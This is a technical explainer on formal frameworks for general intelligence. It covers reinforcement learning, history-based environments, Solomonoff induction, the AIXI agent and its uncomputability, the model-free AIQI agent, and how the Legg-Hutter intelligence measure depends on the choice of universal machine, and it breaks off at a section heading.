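# Formal frameworks for general intelligence and the limits of what they can express

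## What is a formal framework for general intelligence?

A formal framework for general intelligence is a mathematical description of an agent, a world and a goal, general enough to cover many worlds and many goals. Unlike a chess program, which has the rules of chess built in, a general agent has to learn the rules of whatever world it faces, so a theory of such agents needs a way to describe all the worlds they might face.

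The two best-developed frameworks, reinforcement learning and universal artificial intelligence, overlap. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents that learn by trial and error, and it expresses their goals as numerical rewards to maximise. Universal artificial intelligence, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has developed since about 2000, adds an ideal agent, AIXI, whose definition covers every world that a computer program could simulate. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete paradigm of intelligent agents, because it considers the whole problem of an agent with a goal in an uncertain environment. They are less sure that every goal can be expressed as a reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis, which has its own literature.

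### The loop between agent and environment

A simple example is a robot in a flat with two rooms. At each time step, the robot takes one of two actions, stay or cross. Staying always works. Crossing works nine times in ten, because the door sticks. The robot then receives a percept, which consists of an observation (the walls are blue in the left room and green in the right) and a reward (1 if it is now in the right room, 0 if it is in the left). The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. After two steps, it might be "cross, blue, 0; cross, green, 1".

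A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. "Cross when the walls are blue, stay when they are green" is a policy, and so is "cross at every third step". The environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible percept. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history. Nothing else about the robot enters the mathematics, so *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats agent and policy as the same thing.

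The loop leaves open where the reward comes from. In a real robot it might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some preset goal, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on the theory of agents in unknown environments. The agent's job is to collect as much of it as it can over time. But a robot that runs for ever may collect an infinite amount, and infinite totals are useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Under the most common scheme each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, after a history h, is then the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

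$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h \,\right]$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot follows the policy "cross when blue, stay when green". In the right room it earns 1 at every step, so the value there is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Let v be the value in the left room. With probability 0.9 the crossing works, and the robot earns the same 10 from then on. With probability 0.1 it earns nothing and faces the same problem one step later, when rewards are weighted by 0.9. So v = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v, which makes v about 9.89. An equation like this, which expresses a value in terms of the value one step later, is called a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are based on some version of it.

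The discount also determines how far ahead the agent looks. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry all but a small share of the remaining weight. With γ at 0.9, 99% of the weight falls on the next 44 steps; with γ at 0.99, it falls on the next 459. If the weight of step t is instead 1/t², the horizon grows in proportion to how long the agent has been running. The mathematics doesn't determine which scheme is right, so someone has to choose one as part of the agent's goal.

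The calculations so far are planning, because they assume the environment is known. In reinforcement learning proper, the robot has to learn by acting that the door sticks and that the green room gives a reward. Steps used to learn such things (exploration) can't be used to collect the rewards it has already found (exploitation).

### From the current state to the whole history

The robot's flat, as it stands, is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. The state here is the room, and the colour of the walls gives it away. How the robot got there makes no difference, so it needs no memory to act well. In symbols, if o is the latest observation and a the action, the probability of the next percept e satisfies

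$$\mu(e \mid h, a) = \mu(e \mid o, a)$$

This is a strong assumption. Much of reinforcement learning uses MDPs because the assumption lets an algorithm pool what it learns about a state across all its visits.

Suppose now that both rooms are grey, and the robot is rewarded only once, at the end of its shift, if it is then in the right-hand room. Until then, it always perceives grey walls and no reward. If it starts on the left, its best plan is to cross once and then stay, which leaves it in the right-hand room with probability 0.9. Crossing twice would lower that to 0.18. No fixed rule that looks only at the latest percept can express "once and then stay", because the percept is the same before and after crossing, so the robot has to remember what it did.

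In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, what happens next still depends only on the robot's action and the state of the world (the room and the time left in the shift), but the robot sees only an observation that depends on that state and may leave out something relevant. Leike gives the example of shoppers who have to remember what is missing at home because they can't see their kitchen from the supermarket. He also objects that the plain MDP makes the agent more powerful than its environment. A learner's next action depends on its past, so a second learning robot in the flat would break the Markov condition for the first. A POMDP can include the second robot's memory in the hidden state.

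POMDPs are usually defined with a finite set of hidden states, which can't model every environment. Suppose a caretaker behind the door counts the robot's attempts to cross and opens it only when the count is a prime number. No finite set of states can model this door, because the primes never settle into a repeating pattern. The general, history-based setting therefore drops the hidden state as well, and lets the next percept and reward depend in any way on everything that has happened so far. In chess, for example, two winning positions can earn different rewards because of the strategy that led to them, as *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) points out.

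Another assumption often accompanies MDPs and POMDPs, though it isn't part of their definition: the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls a model ergodic if every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and weakly communicating if for any two states some policy does. The two-room flat is weakly communicating but not ergodic, since a robot that always stays never sees the other room. Both conditions rule out traps, such as a door that locks for good, but the history-based setting allows them. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object more to the assumptions that accompany the MDP than to the MDP itself, so they do not think a switch to POMDPs would help much.

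### Programs, universal machines and priors

The class of all conceivable environments is too broad for most purposes. An agent that must take every one of them seriously can't use the past to predict the future, because any past could be followed by any future in some environment. The standard restriction is to computable environments.

A function is computable if some program, given the input, produces the answer after finitely many steps. Alan Turing made this exact in the 1930s with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including a description of any other Turing machine, and an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could do the same. An environment is computable, roughly, if a program can take any history and action and calculate the probabilities of the next percept to any desired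 precision. The sticking door and the caretaker with his primes are both computable. A caretaker who opens the door at the nth attempt only if the nth program in some complete list of programs eventually stops is not computable, because Turing proved that no program can determine this for every n.

Leike argues that the restriction probably doesn't leave out anything real, because current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes the computability of physical processes as a widely accepted conjecture and names the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter. The conjecture is a reasonable inference from current physics, but nobody has proved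 it.

There are still infinitely many computable environments, and the agent does not know which one it is in. It therefore needs a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before the agent has any evidence. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the door, that it sticks one time in ten and that it is permanently locked, and gives each a weight of one half. The robot tries the door and fails to open it. This outcome has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so by Bayes' rule the weight of "locked" rises to about 91%, and to about 99% after a second failure.

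Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have equal weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) follows the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and weights each environment by the length of the program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter credits Epicurus with the advice to discard no hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham with the preference for simple ones. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and a machine with a built-in instruction for two-room flats would need only a very short program to produce the robot's world. But any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size, so theorists often treat the choice of machine as harmless, although Genewein and colleagues allow that it may matter in practice.

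Evidence can only shift weight among hypotheses that started with nonzero weight. If the door obeys a rule the robot never considered, no number of attempts will teach the robot that rule. Realizability is the condition that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and much of what follows depends on it.

### What such a framework is for

The first use of a formal framework is to define the ideal, even though nobody builds a robot by listing all computable environments. Hutter argues that debates about intelligence have gone in circles because the field has no agreed definition, and that even an imperfect formal one would let researchers compare approaches and judge progress. He concedes that human intelligence may be too messy to formalise, but thinks ideal rational behaviour can be formalised. He also distinguishes the basic loop of agent and environment, which he considers only a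 framework, from a theory that specifies everything. For example, "Maximise expected reward in any environment from this class" does not specify how an agent should weigh good results in some environments against bad results in others. Leike states the general problem in nearly those words and says he kept it vague on purpose.

A second use of a formal framework is to prove limits on how capable machines could become. Genewein and colleagues use the ideal agent as an upper bound on what any system could achieve on average or learn from a given amount of data, whereas extrapolation starts from what today's systems can do.

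Guidance for design is the weakest of the three. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for a modern combustion engine, and they acknowledge that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. Leike proposes reading AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the engineering, and he observed in 2016 that neural networks easily outperformed the programs that tried to approximate it. The theory does offer some design advice. Many practical agents explore by occasionally taking a random action, which rarely works when the first reward is far away. Leike's analysis suggests that an agent should instead explore without interruption for about as long as its effective horizon.

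### Four ways to fall short

Critics often say that these frameworks "cannot capture" something. This complaint can mean at least four different things, which call for different replies.

The simplest limit is a gap in expressiveness, the range of goals, agents or environments that a framework can represent. In the two-room MDP, if the rooms are the only states, no Markov reward (a reward that depends only on the latest state, action and next state) can reward the robot for only its first visit to the right room, because the first crossing and the tenth must earn the same reward. Likewise, a framework that admits only computable environments cannot represent the caretaker who consults the list of halting programs.

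Such a gap can often be closed, and a small change may be enough. Adding one bit to the state, recording whether the robot has been in the right room before, makes the first-visit reward Markov and gives a perfectly good model. The state can also be made to include the whole history. Leike notes that a POMDP with infinitely many states can model any environment this way. But a history only gets longer, so no state ever recurs, and the robot can't apply what it learns in one state to the next unless something further specifies which histories are similar. This is an empty re-encoding, a representation that explains nothing. There is no sharp line between useful and empty re-encodings, and several of the disputes over reward are about where a given re-encoding falls between them.

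A framework can also describe an environment without guaranteeing that an agent will learn to do well in it. Suppose the flat has two identical doors, one to the right room and one to a cupboard that locks behind the robot for ever. The history-based setting can easily describe this flat, but it doesn't guarantee that any way of learning will turn out well. A robot that tries neither door never finds the reward, and a robot that tries one may never get out. One can get a guarantee by assuming that there are no traps, or that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Bowling and Elelimy prefer to weaken the guarantee instead. They borrow from the theory of slot-machine problems, where one can show, with hardly any assumptions about the machines, that a player did nearly as well as they would have by always playing the machine that turned out best.

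The last limit is incomputability. A definition can be exact, cover everything one wants and come with a proof of optimality, even though no program can carry it out. AIXI is the standard example. This is a more serious problem than slowness. A program could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but it would take too long to run.

These distinctions matter because a reply to one complaint is easily mistaken for a reply to another. If someone objects that MDPs cannot represent a certain goal, the reply that they can if histories serve as states addresses expressiveness but may be of no practical use. Fixing one problem can also make others worse. Widening the class of environments closes gaps in expressiveness, but any guarantee must then hold in more environments, including some very unfavorable ones, and the ideal agent for the wider class is generally harder to compute.

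## How does AIXI define an agent for every computable environment?

AIXI combines a method for predicting with a method for choosing actions. Ray Solomonoff published the prediction method in 1964, for an observer who does not act on the world. In 2000, Hutter added actions and rewards, so that the same method could predict what each action would lead to.

### Solomonoff induction

Suppose an observer has seen the bits 010101 and has to guess the next one. Solomonoff assumes that some program is producing the bits, but the observer doesn't know which. The observer lists all the programs for a fixed universal Turing machine and gives each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). The observer then runs them all and drops every program whose output contradicts the bits seen so far. To predict the next bit, the observer compares the total weight of the surviving programs that print 0 next with the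 total weight of those that print 1.

One survivor prints "01" for ever. Another prints "01" three times and then only ones. It makes the opposite prediction, but it needs extra bits to specify when to switch, so it has less weight. In symbols, the total weight of the programs p whose output on the machine U starts with the string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{starts with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

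and the probability that the bit b comes next is M(xb)/M(x). M(x) is also the chance that the machine prints x first if its program comes from coin tosses, since a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Some programs print a few bits and then compute for ever without printing another, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. This looks like a technicality, but it causes trouble for AIXI later.

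The source may also be random, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a strong bound that Hutter proved in 2001. If a predictor who knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E + O(√E). For example, if a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, someone who knows this always guesses heads and is wrong about 1,000 times in 10,000 tosses. Solomonoff's method makes at most a fixed multiple of √1,000 (about 32) more errors, and these extra errors shrink towards zero as a share of all guesses as the tosses continue.

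The bound applies to an observer whose guesses don't affect the data, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Much of the difficulty with AIXI comes from this difference.

### The action formula

In its simplest version, AIXI lives for a fixed number of steps, m. Hutter writes the action it takes at step k in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

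The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts (observations o and rewards r). Programs that contradict the history contribute nothing, and shorter programs get more weight than longer ones. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Multiplying it by the last sum weights the reward in each possible future by how plausible that future is.

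To the left of the bracket, maxima and sums alternate in order of time. Each maximum picks the agent's best action, and each sum averages over the percepts that could follow, which the agent can't choose. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it assumes its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, whereas AIXI averages over replies. The outermost operator, arg max, returns the best action rather than its value.

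Leike and Hutter use a more general version with discounted rewards and no fixed lifetime. It replaces the sum over programs with a universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all the environments ν in a class:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here ν(e‖a) is the probability that ν produces the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a, and w is the prior weight. AIXI is the best policy for an agent in ξ.

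### A case with two surviving programs

Suppose the robot finds a grey button and a red button on the wall, and suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs could describe them. Under a program of 2 bits, neither button ever pays anything. The robot presses grey and receives a reward of 0.5, which eliminates that program. The two that remain agree about grey and disagree about red:

| | Length | Weight | Posterior | Grey pays | Red pays |
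|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Program B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing each weight by the total, 5/32, gives the posteriors. The formula omits this division because it would scale the value of every action equally.

If the robot has one step left, grey is worth 0.5 and red is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, so it presses grey. With two steps left, it presses red first. It would learn nothing from pressing grey, so its best next move would be to press grey again, for a total of 1. If it presses red, then with probability 0.2 it receives 1, knows that B is true, and presses red again for a total of 2. With probability 0.8 it receives 0.3, knows that A is true, and switches to grey for a total of 0.8. On average, starting with red is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04. The robot explores because it plans ahead and takes into account what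 it will have learned by the next step, even though the formula contains no bonus for curiosity.

### What the class includes and what it fixes

AIXI's class of environments includes both the one with the caretaker who counts in primes and the one with the cupboard that locks permanently. Leike and Hutter's version extends beyond the computable environments to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if those probabilities add up to less than one. When they do, the percepts may stop coming, which can be pictured as the world ending. Theorists accept these environments because no program can separate the ones where percepts may stop from the ones where they don't, and because the universal mixture then belongs to the class. Because the class is so large, Leike and Hutter consider it a rather weak assumption that the true environment is in it.

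The designer must still fix the sets of actions and percepts in advance, and both must be finite. The robot's camera may have any finite number of pixels, but the robot can't later gain an action that wasn't listed. Every percept must include a reward, which Leike and Hutter keep between 0 and 1, and the discount weights must have a finite sum. Percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones. Under these conditions, every environment in the class has an optimal policy. The designer must also choose a universal machine, which can drastically affect the agent's behaviour, and assume that the agent's own workings lie outside the environment.

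None of this gives AIXI any knowledge of the world. Hutter remarks that a humanoid robot running AIXI would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery.

### What AIXI provably achieves

By construction, no policy has a higher expected value than AIXI under the universal mixture. It takes more work to show that AIXI does well in the one environment it actually inhabits. The main positive result is that it learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. If the true environment μ is in the class and the agent follows the policy π, then with probability one

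$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) \to 0$$

as the history h grows. In words, the value the agent expects from its policy approaches the value the policy really has. The reason is that μ has some positive weight w in the mixture. Whatever happens, the mixture gave it at least w times its true probability, so the mixture can't be badly wrong for ever about things that keep happening. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that predictions must converge under this condition.

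The theorem covers only histories that the policy produces. If the robot with two buttons lives forever and has a discount factor γ, red is worth trying only if γ is above 0.375. With γ at 0.3, the robot always presses grey. Its predictions about grey are perfect, but its posteriors for A and B stay at 0.8 and 0.2, because pressing grey never produces evidence about red. If B is true, the robot collects half the reward it could have had and never finds out. Pressing grey was still the better choice given its prior and discount factor.

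The example reflects a general limit. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem that Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 about strong asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment of the class, the agent's value eventually comes within some tolerance ε of the optimum and stays there. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves this for any ε below 1/4.

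In 2002, Hutter proved a conditional guarantee. Suppose another policy, which Kim and Lee call the historic policy, has produced the history so far. If some policy could take over and approach optimal value in every environment of the class, AIXI can too. Such a policy is called self-optimizing. If the historic policy pressed red even once, AIXI can tell from the history which program is true and takes over without loss. If it pressed only grey, nobody could be sure which button to press next, so the condition fails and the guarantee doesn't apply.

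Hutter also reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, although Leike later proved that every policy has this property over the class of all computable environments. Hutter adds that AIXI learns from an informative teacher. When AIXI is rewarded for correct predictions, the proved results are much weaker than Solomonoff's bound, and in 2012 Hutter called them weak and limited.

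### How uncomputable AIXI is

The proof that no program can compute AIXI uses the theorem about AIXI's own behaviour. If a program could compute AIXI, someone could write another program, an environment that simulates AIXI and compares the agent's actions with the simulation. This environment gives no reward until the agent does something AIXI would not do, and a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

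This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight w. There, AIXI would receive no reward and learn to expect none, so the value it expected would eventually fall below w. But the history would always be consistent with the environment, so the environment's posterior weight would still be at least w, and any deviation would have an expected value of at least w × 1. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The argument works for every universal machine.

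Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank functions by how far they are from being computable. The first level contains the computable functions, for which a program gives the answer and stops. The second level adds the limit-computable functions, for which a program can approach the answer by repeatedly revising a provisional one, but nobody can tell when the current answer is good enough. Above that level, no ordinary program can even approach the answer this way. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be of any use as a guide to practical research.

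The companion paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that Solomonoff's predictions pass this test. AIXI has two further problems. One involves ties. The agent may take either of two actions with exactly equal value, but it can be extremely hard to determine whether the values are equal. Accepting any policy whose value is always within some small ε of the best solves this problem.

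The other problem comes from environments that end. Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that go on for ever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent chooses between two actions. One earns a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The other earns a tiny reward, and then the world continues with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the tiny reward, so it doesn't maximise expected reward. Leike and Hutter replace the definition with a recursive one, in which a reward counts whether or not the world ends afterwards. They decline to debate whether it is reasonable to expect the world to end, and say their main motive is to improve computability.

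They prove that each version lies no higher than the following levels:

| Version of AIXI | Exact optimum | Within ε of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, infinite horizon | level 4 | level 3 |
| Original definition, finite lifetime | level 3 | level 2 (limit computable) |
| Recursive definition, infinite horizon | level 3 | level 2 (limit computable) |

In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit computable. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least some universal machines, AIXI as originally defined with an infinite horizon is not limit computable, and neither is any near-optimal policy. For universal machines in general, they prove only that AIXI isn't computable. They also prove that, for every universal machine, the recursive version of AIXI has a limit-computable policy within ε of the optimum.

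Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the agent knew its environment, the environment were certain never to end, and the discount were computable, a program could compute a near-optimal policy.

### Approximations that run

Limit computability doesn't provide a usable agent, since the program might take longer than the age of the universe to settle on its first action. Hutter's early answer was AIXItl, which limits computing time to t and program length to l. He describes this scaled-down version as still provably optimal but computationally intractable. It is intractable because there are so many possible programs, about 10³⁰ even at a length of only 100 bits.

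MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, gives up universality for speed. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression technique that takes a weighted average of models, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. Updating the average takes time proportional to that number, but the limited memory means that MC-AIXI-CTW could not have learned the caretaker's primes. It also replaces the full search over futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

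Hutter thought this answered the criticism that universal artificial intelligence was only a theory. He wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. DQN, a neural network system from Google DeepMind, partly achieved this first. Leike reports that it reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns how much reward to expect from each action without building a model of the game.

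### A universal agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee's Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI) is the first model-free agent with an optimality proof for general environments. All earlier agents with such proofs were model-based, meaning that they predicted percepts and used the predictions to plan. AIQI uses Bayesian induction like Solomonoff's, but it predicts the return of each available action, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps, rounded to one of M levels. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. It never simulates the world or searches through possible futures.

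The robot can't know a return until H more steps have passed. AIQI therefore inserts a completed return into its record only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, and runs N predictors side by side so that one is due at each step.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, one can choose these numbers so that, with probability one, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the optimum. This is the strong asymptotic optimality that AIXI lacks. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow one random action in 1,000 steps, 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a return recorded every 104 steps.

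AIQI's random actions make it try every action again and again, so its predictions also become accurate for actions it would otherwise avoid. A robot that ran AIQI would eventually find out about the red button. Once the predictions are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will behave later. Its total shortfall from the optimum is then at most a small loss at the current step plus γ times the expected shortfall from the next step on. Applying this inequality repeatedly makes the remaining shortfall arbitrarily small.

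AIXI needs only the true environment to be among its hypotheses, but AIQI's guarantee requires its hypotheses to include the true distribution of its own returns. That distribution depends on how AIQI will act, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, a known but uncomputable device. Their theorem also concerns only the long run and gives no rate of learning. Nor does it rule out permanent mistakes. A robot that can lock itself in a cupboard will eventually do so if it never stops trying random actions. The theorem still holds in that case because it compares AIQI with the best policy from its current history, and no policy can earn a reward once the robot is locked in.

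AIQI also fares worse than AIXI when it has to learn from another policy's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, which works like a combination lock, entering 1 at every press earns a reward of 1. Starting with 1 and later entering another digit earns nothing, and starting with any other digit earns a small reward δ. After starting with 1, the historic policy completes the code with probability only δ/2. AIQI learns from this record that starting with 1 is worth less under that policy than starting with another digit, so when it takes over it avoids 1 except in its random moves. AIXI's conditional guarantee holds here because a policy that always enters 1 is self-optimizing.

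The same proof technique works for Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that predicts its own actions as well as the environment's percepts, if it too takes occasional random actions. Kim and Lee consider the assumptions behind the earlier proof that Self-AIXI is optimal unjustified.

Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on simplified poker, a small grid world, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Both agents used context tree weighting. AIQI earned more reward in the same running time, mainly because it chooses actions much faster without a tree search. To keep the experiment manageable, Kim and Lee shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's runs and, in the grid world, reduced the number of futures it simulated. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play in these games with orders of magnitude more computation.

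## Does AIXI set an objective standard of intelligence?

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own universal mixture. If that mixture fairly represented the worlds an agent might face, AIXI would be a natural standard, and any other agent could be scored by how close its expected reward comes to AIXI's. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed such a score. Whether the score is objective depends on how much it changes with the choice of universal machine.

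### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter started from experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then replaced each part with mathematics. Goals become rewards, because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, any more than a dog does. The range of environments becomes every computable environment whose rewards add up to at most 1. This cap keeps totals finite, as discounting does, but nobody has to choose how far ahead the agent should look. The score of a policy π is its value in each environment μ, weighted by simplicity and summed:

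$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen universal machine.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Ockham's razor, which ordinary intelligence tests also rely on. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but tests don't accept 58 as correct. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. The weights depend on an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. A very complex environment may give the full reward whatever the agent does.

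The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and acts randomly 10% of the time, scores higher. It scores higher still if it remembers two steps instead of one, since it can then learn patterns such as alternating between two actions. AIXI has the highest possible score. The amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its score. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level reasoning wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

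They also list objectivity among the measure's virtues, saying it depends on no subjective criteria. But they concede in the same list that changing the universal machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine is simple.

### A prior that enforces a dogma

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy.

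Take the robot with a grey button and a red button, and let the policy be "always press grey". Now add a hypothesis, ν. As long as the robot presses grey, ν gives exactly the same predictions as an ordinary universal mixture ξ. If the robot ever presses red, every reward from then on is 0. This environment belongs to AIXI's class, so a universal prior may give it a great deal of weight. Leike and Hutter combine the two like this:

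$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The result is still a universal mixture, because every environment in the class keeps some weight.

While the robot presses grey, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so nothing it sees can change the ratio of their weights, which stays at 1 to ε. With ε at 0.01, the robot remains about 99% sure that red leads to endless zeros. Suppose values run from 0 to 1. Pressing red is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Pressing grey is worth whatever ξ predicts, which will be close to 0.5 once grey has given a reward of 0.5 for long enough. The robot departs from the policy only if the expected value of following it falls to about 0.01, so while grey keeps giving 0.5, the robot never finds out whether red gives 1.

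In the earlier example with two buttons, a more patient robot would have tried red. Patience doesn't help here, because the bound of 0.0099 holds for any discount. The policy doesn't have to be sensible either. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this policy, so AIXI does worse than random guessing. The exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. When following the policy would mean making a guess that is almost certainly wrong, the agent expects almost no reward for it and deviates from the policy.

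Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its universal machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing them on. All keys have equal weight, so each press is equally likely to count as red or grey. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the proof fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

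Neither construction harms prediction as much. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic sequence, the number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. If a new machine needs a 200-bit interpreter to run the old machine's programs, the bound grows by 200 times that multiple, however long the sequence is. This increase may be large, and on a machine with no program shorter than m bits, the bound doesn't exclude errors on all of the first m guesses. Prediction is less vulnerable because a predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so a hypothesis that keeps making wrong predictions keeps losing weight. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a bad hypothesis about the other actions.

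### What remains of optimality

Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI agent can score badly on the Legg-Hutter measure. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that tries to minimise its reward. For any machine used for scoring, AIXI can be defined with another machine that brings its score as close to this minimum as one likes. One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the scoring machine. If AIXI's first action is to press grey, the scoring machine can be chosen to give nearly all the weight to an environment where starting with grey earns a reward of 0 forever and starting with anything else earns a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts with red scores almost 1. With another choice of scoring machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

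AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever reference machine is used, but so is every other policy. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's next action and 0 forever if it doesn't. B does worse than A there, which is a contradiction. The argument works even if A is uncomputable, because the environment needs to contain only one of A's actions. These environments are finite POMDPs, so the result still holds if the class is restricted to finite POMDPs.

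Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. They say AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but call it a relative theory of intelligence.

The theorems show what some priors do, and those priors may not be typical. Nobody would accidentally pick a dogmatic machine that puts half its weight on a single threat. But an objective standard has to exclude such machines for a stated reason, and the definition of a universal machine doesn't provide one.

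### Searching for a natural machine

One could try to justify the choice of universal machine by defining a natural one. Markus Müller made the best-known attempt in 2010. He had machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable distribution over machines that would identify the simplest ones, but no such distribution exists.

Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter's figures show that this would exclude little. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the programs of the machine it was built from. In the other direction, the interpreter's length is mainly that of a description of the original machine, the policy and ε, and "always press grey" has a short description. Leike and Hutter themselves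 object that the test only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine.

### More exploration, and mistakes that last

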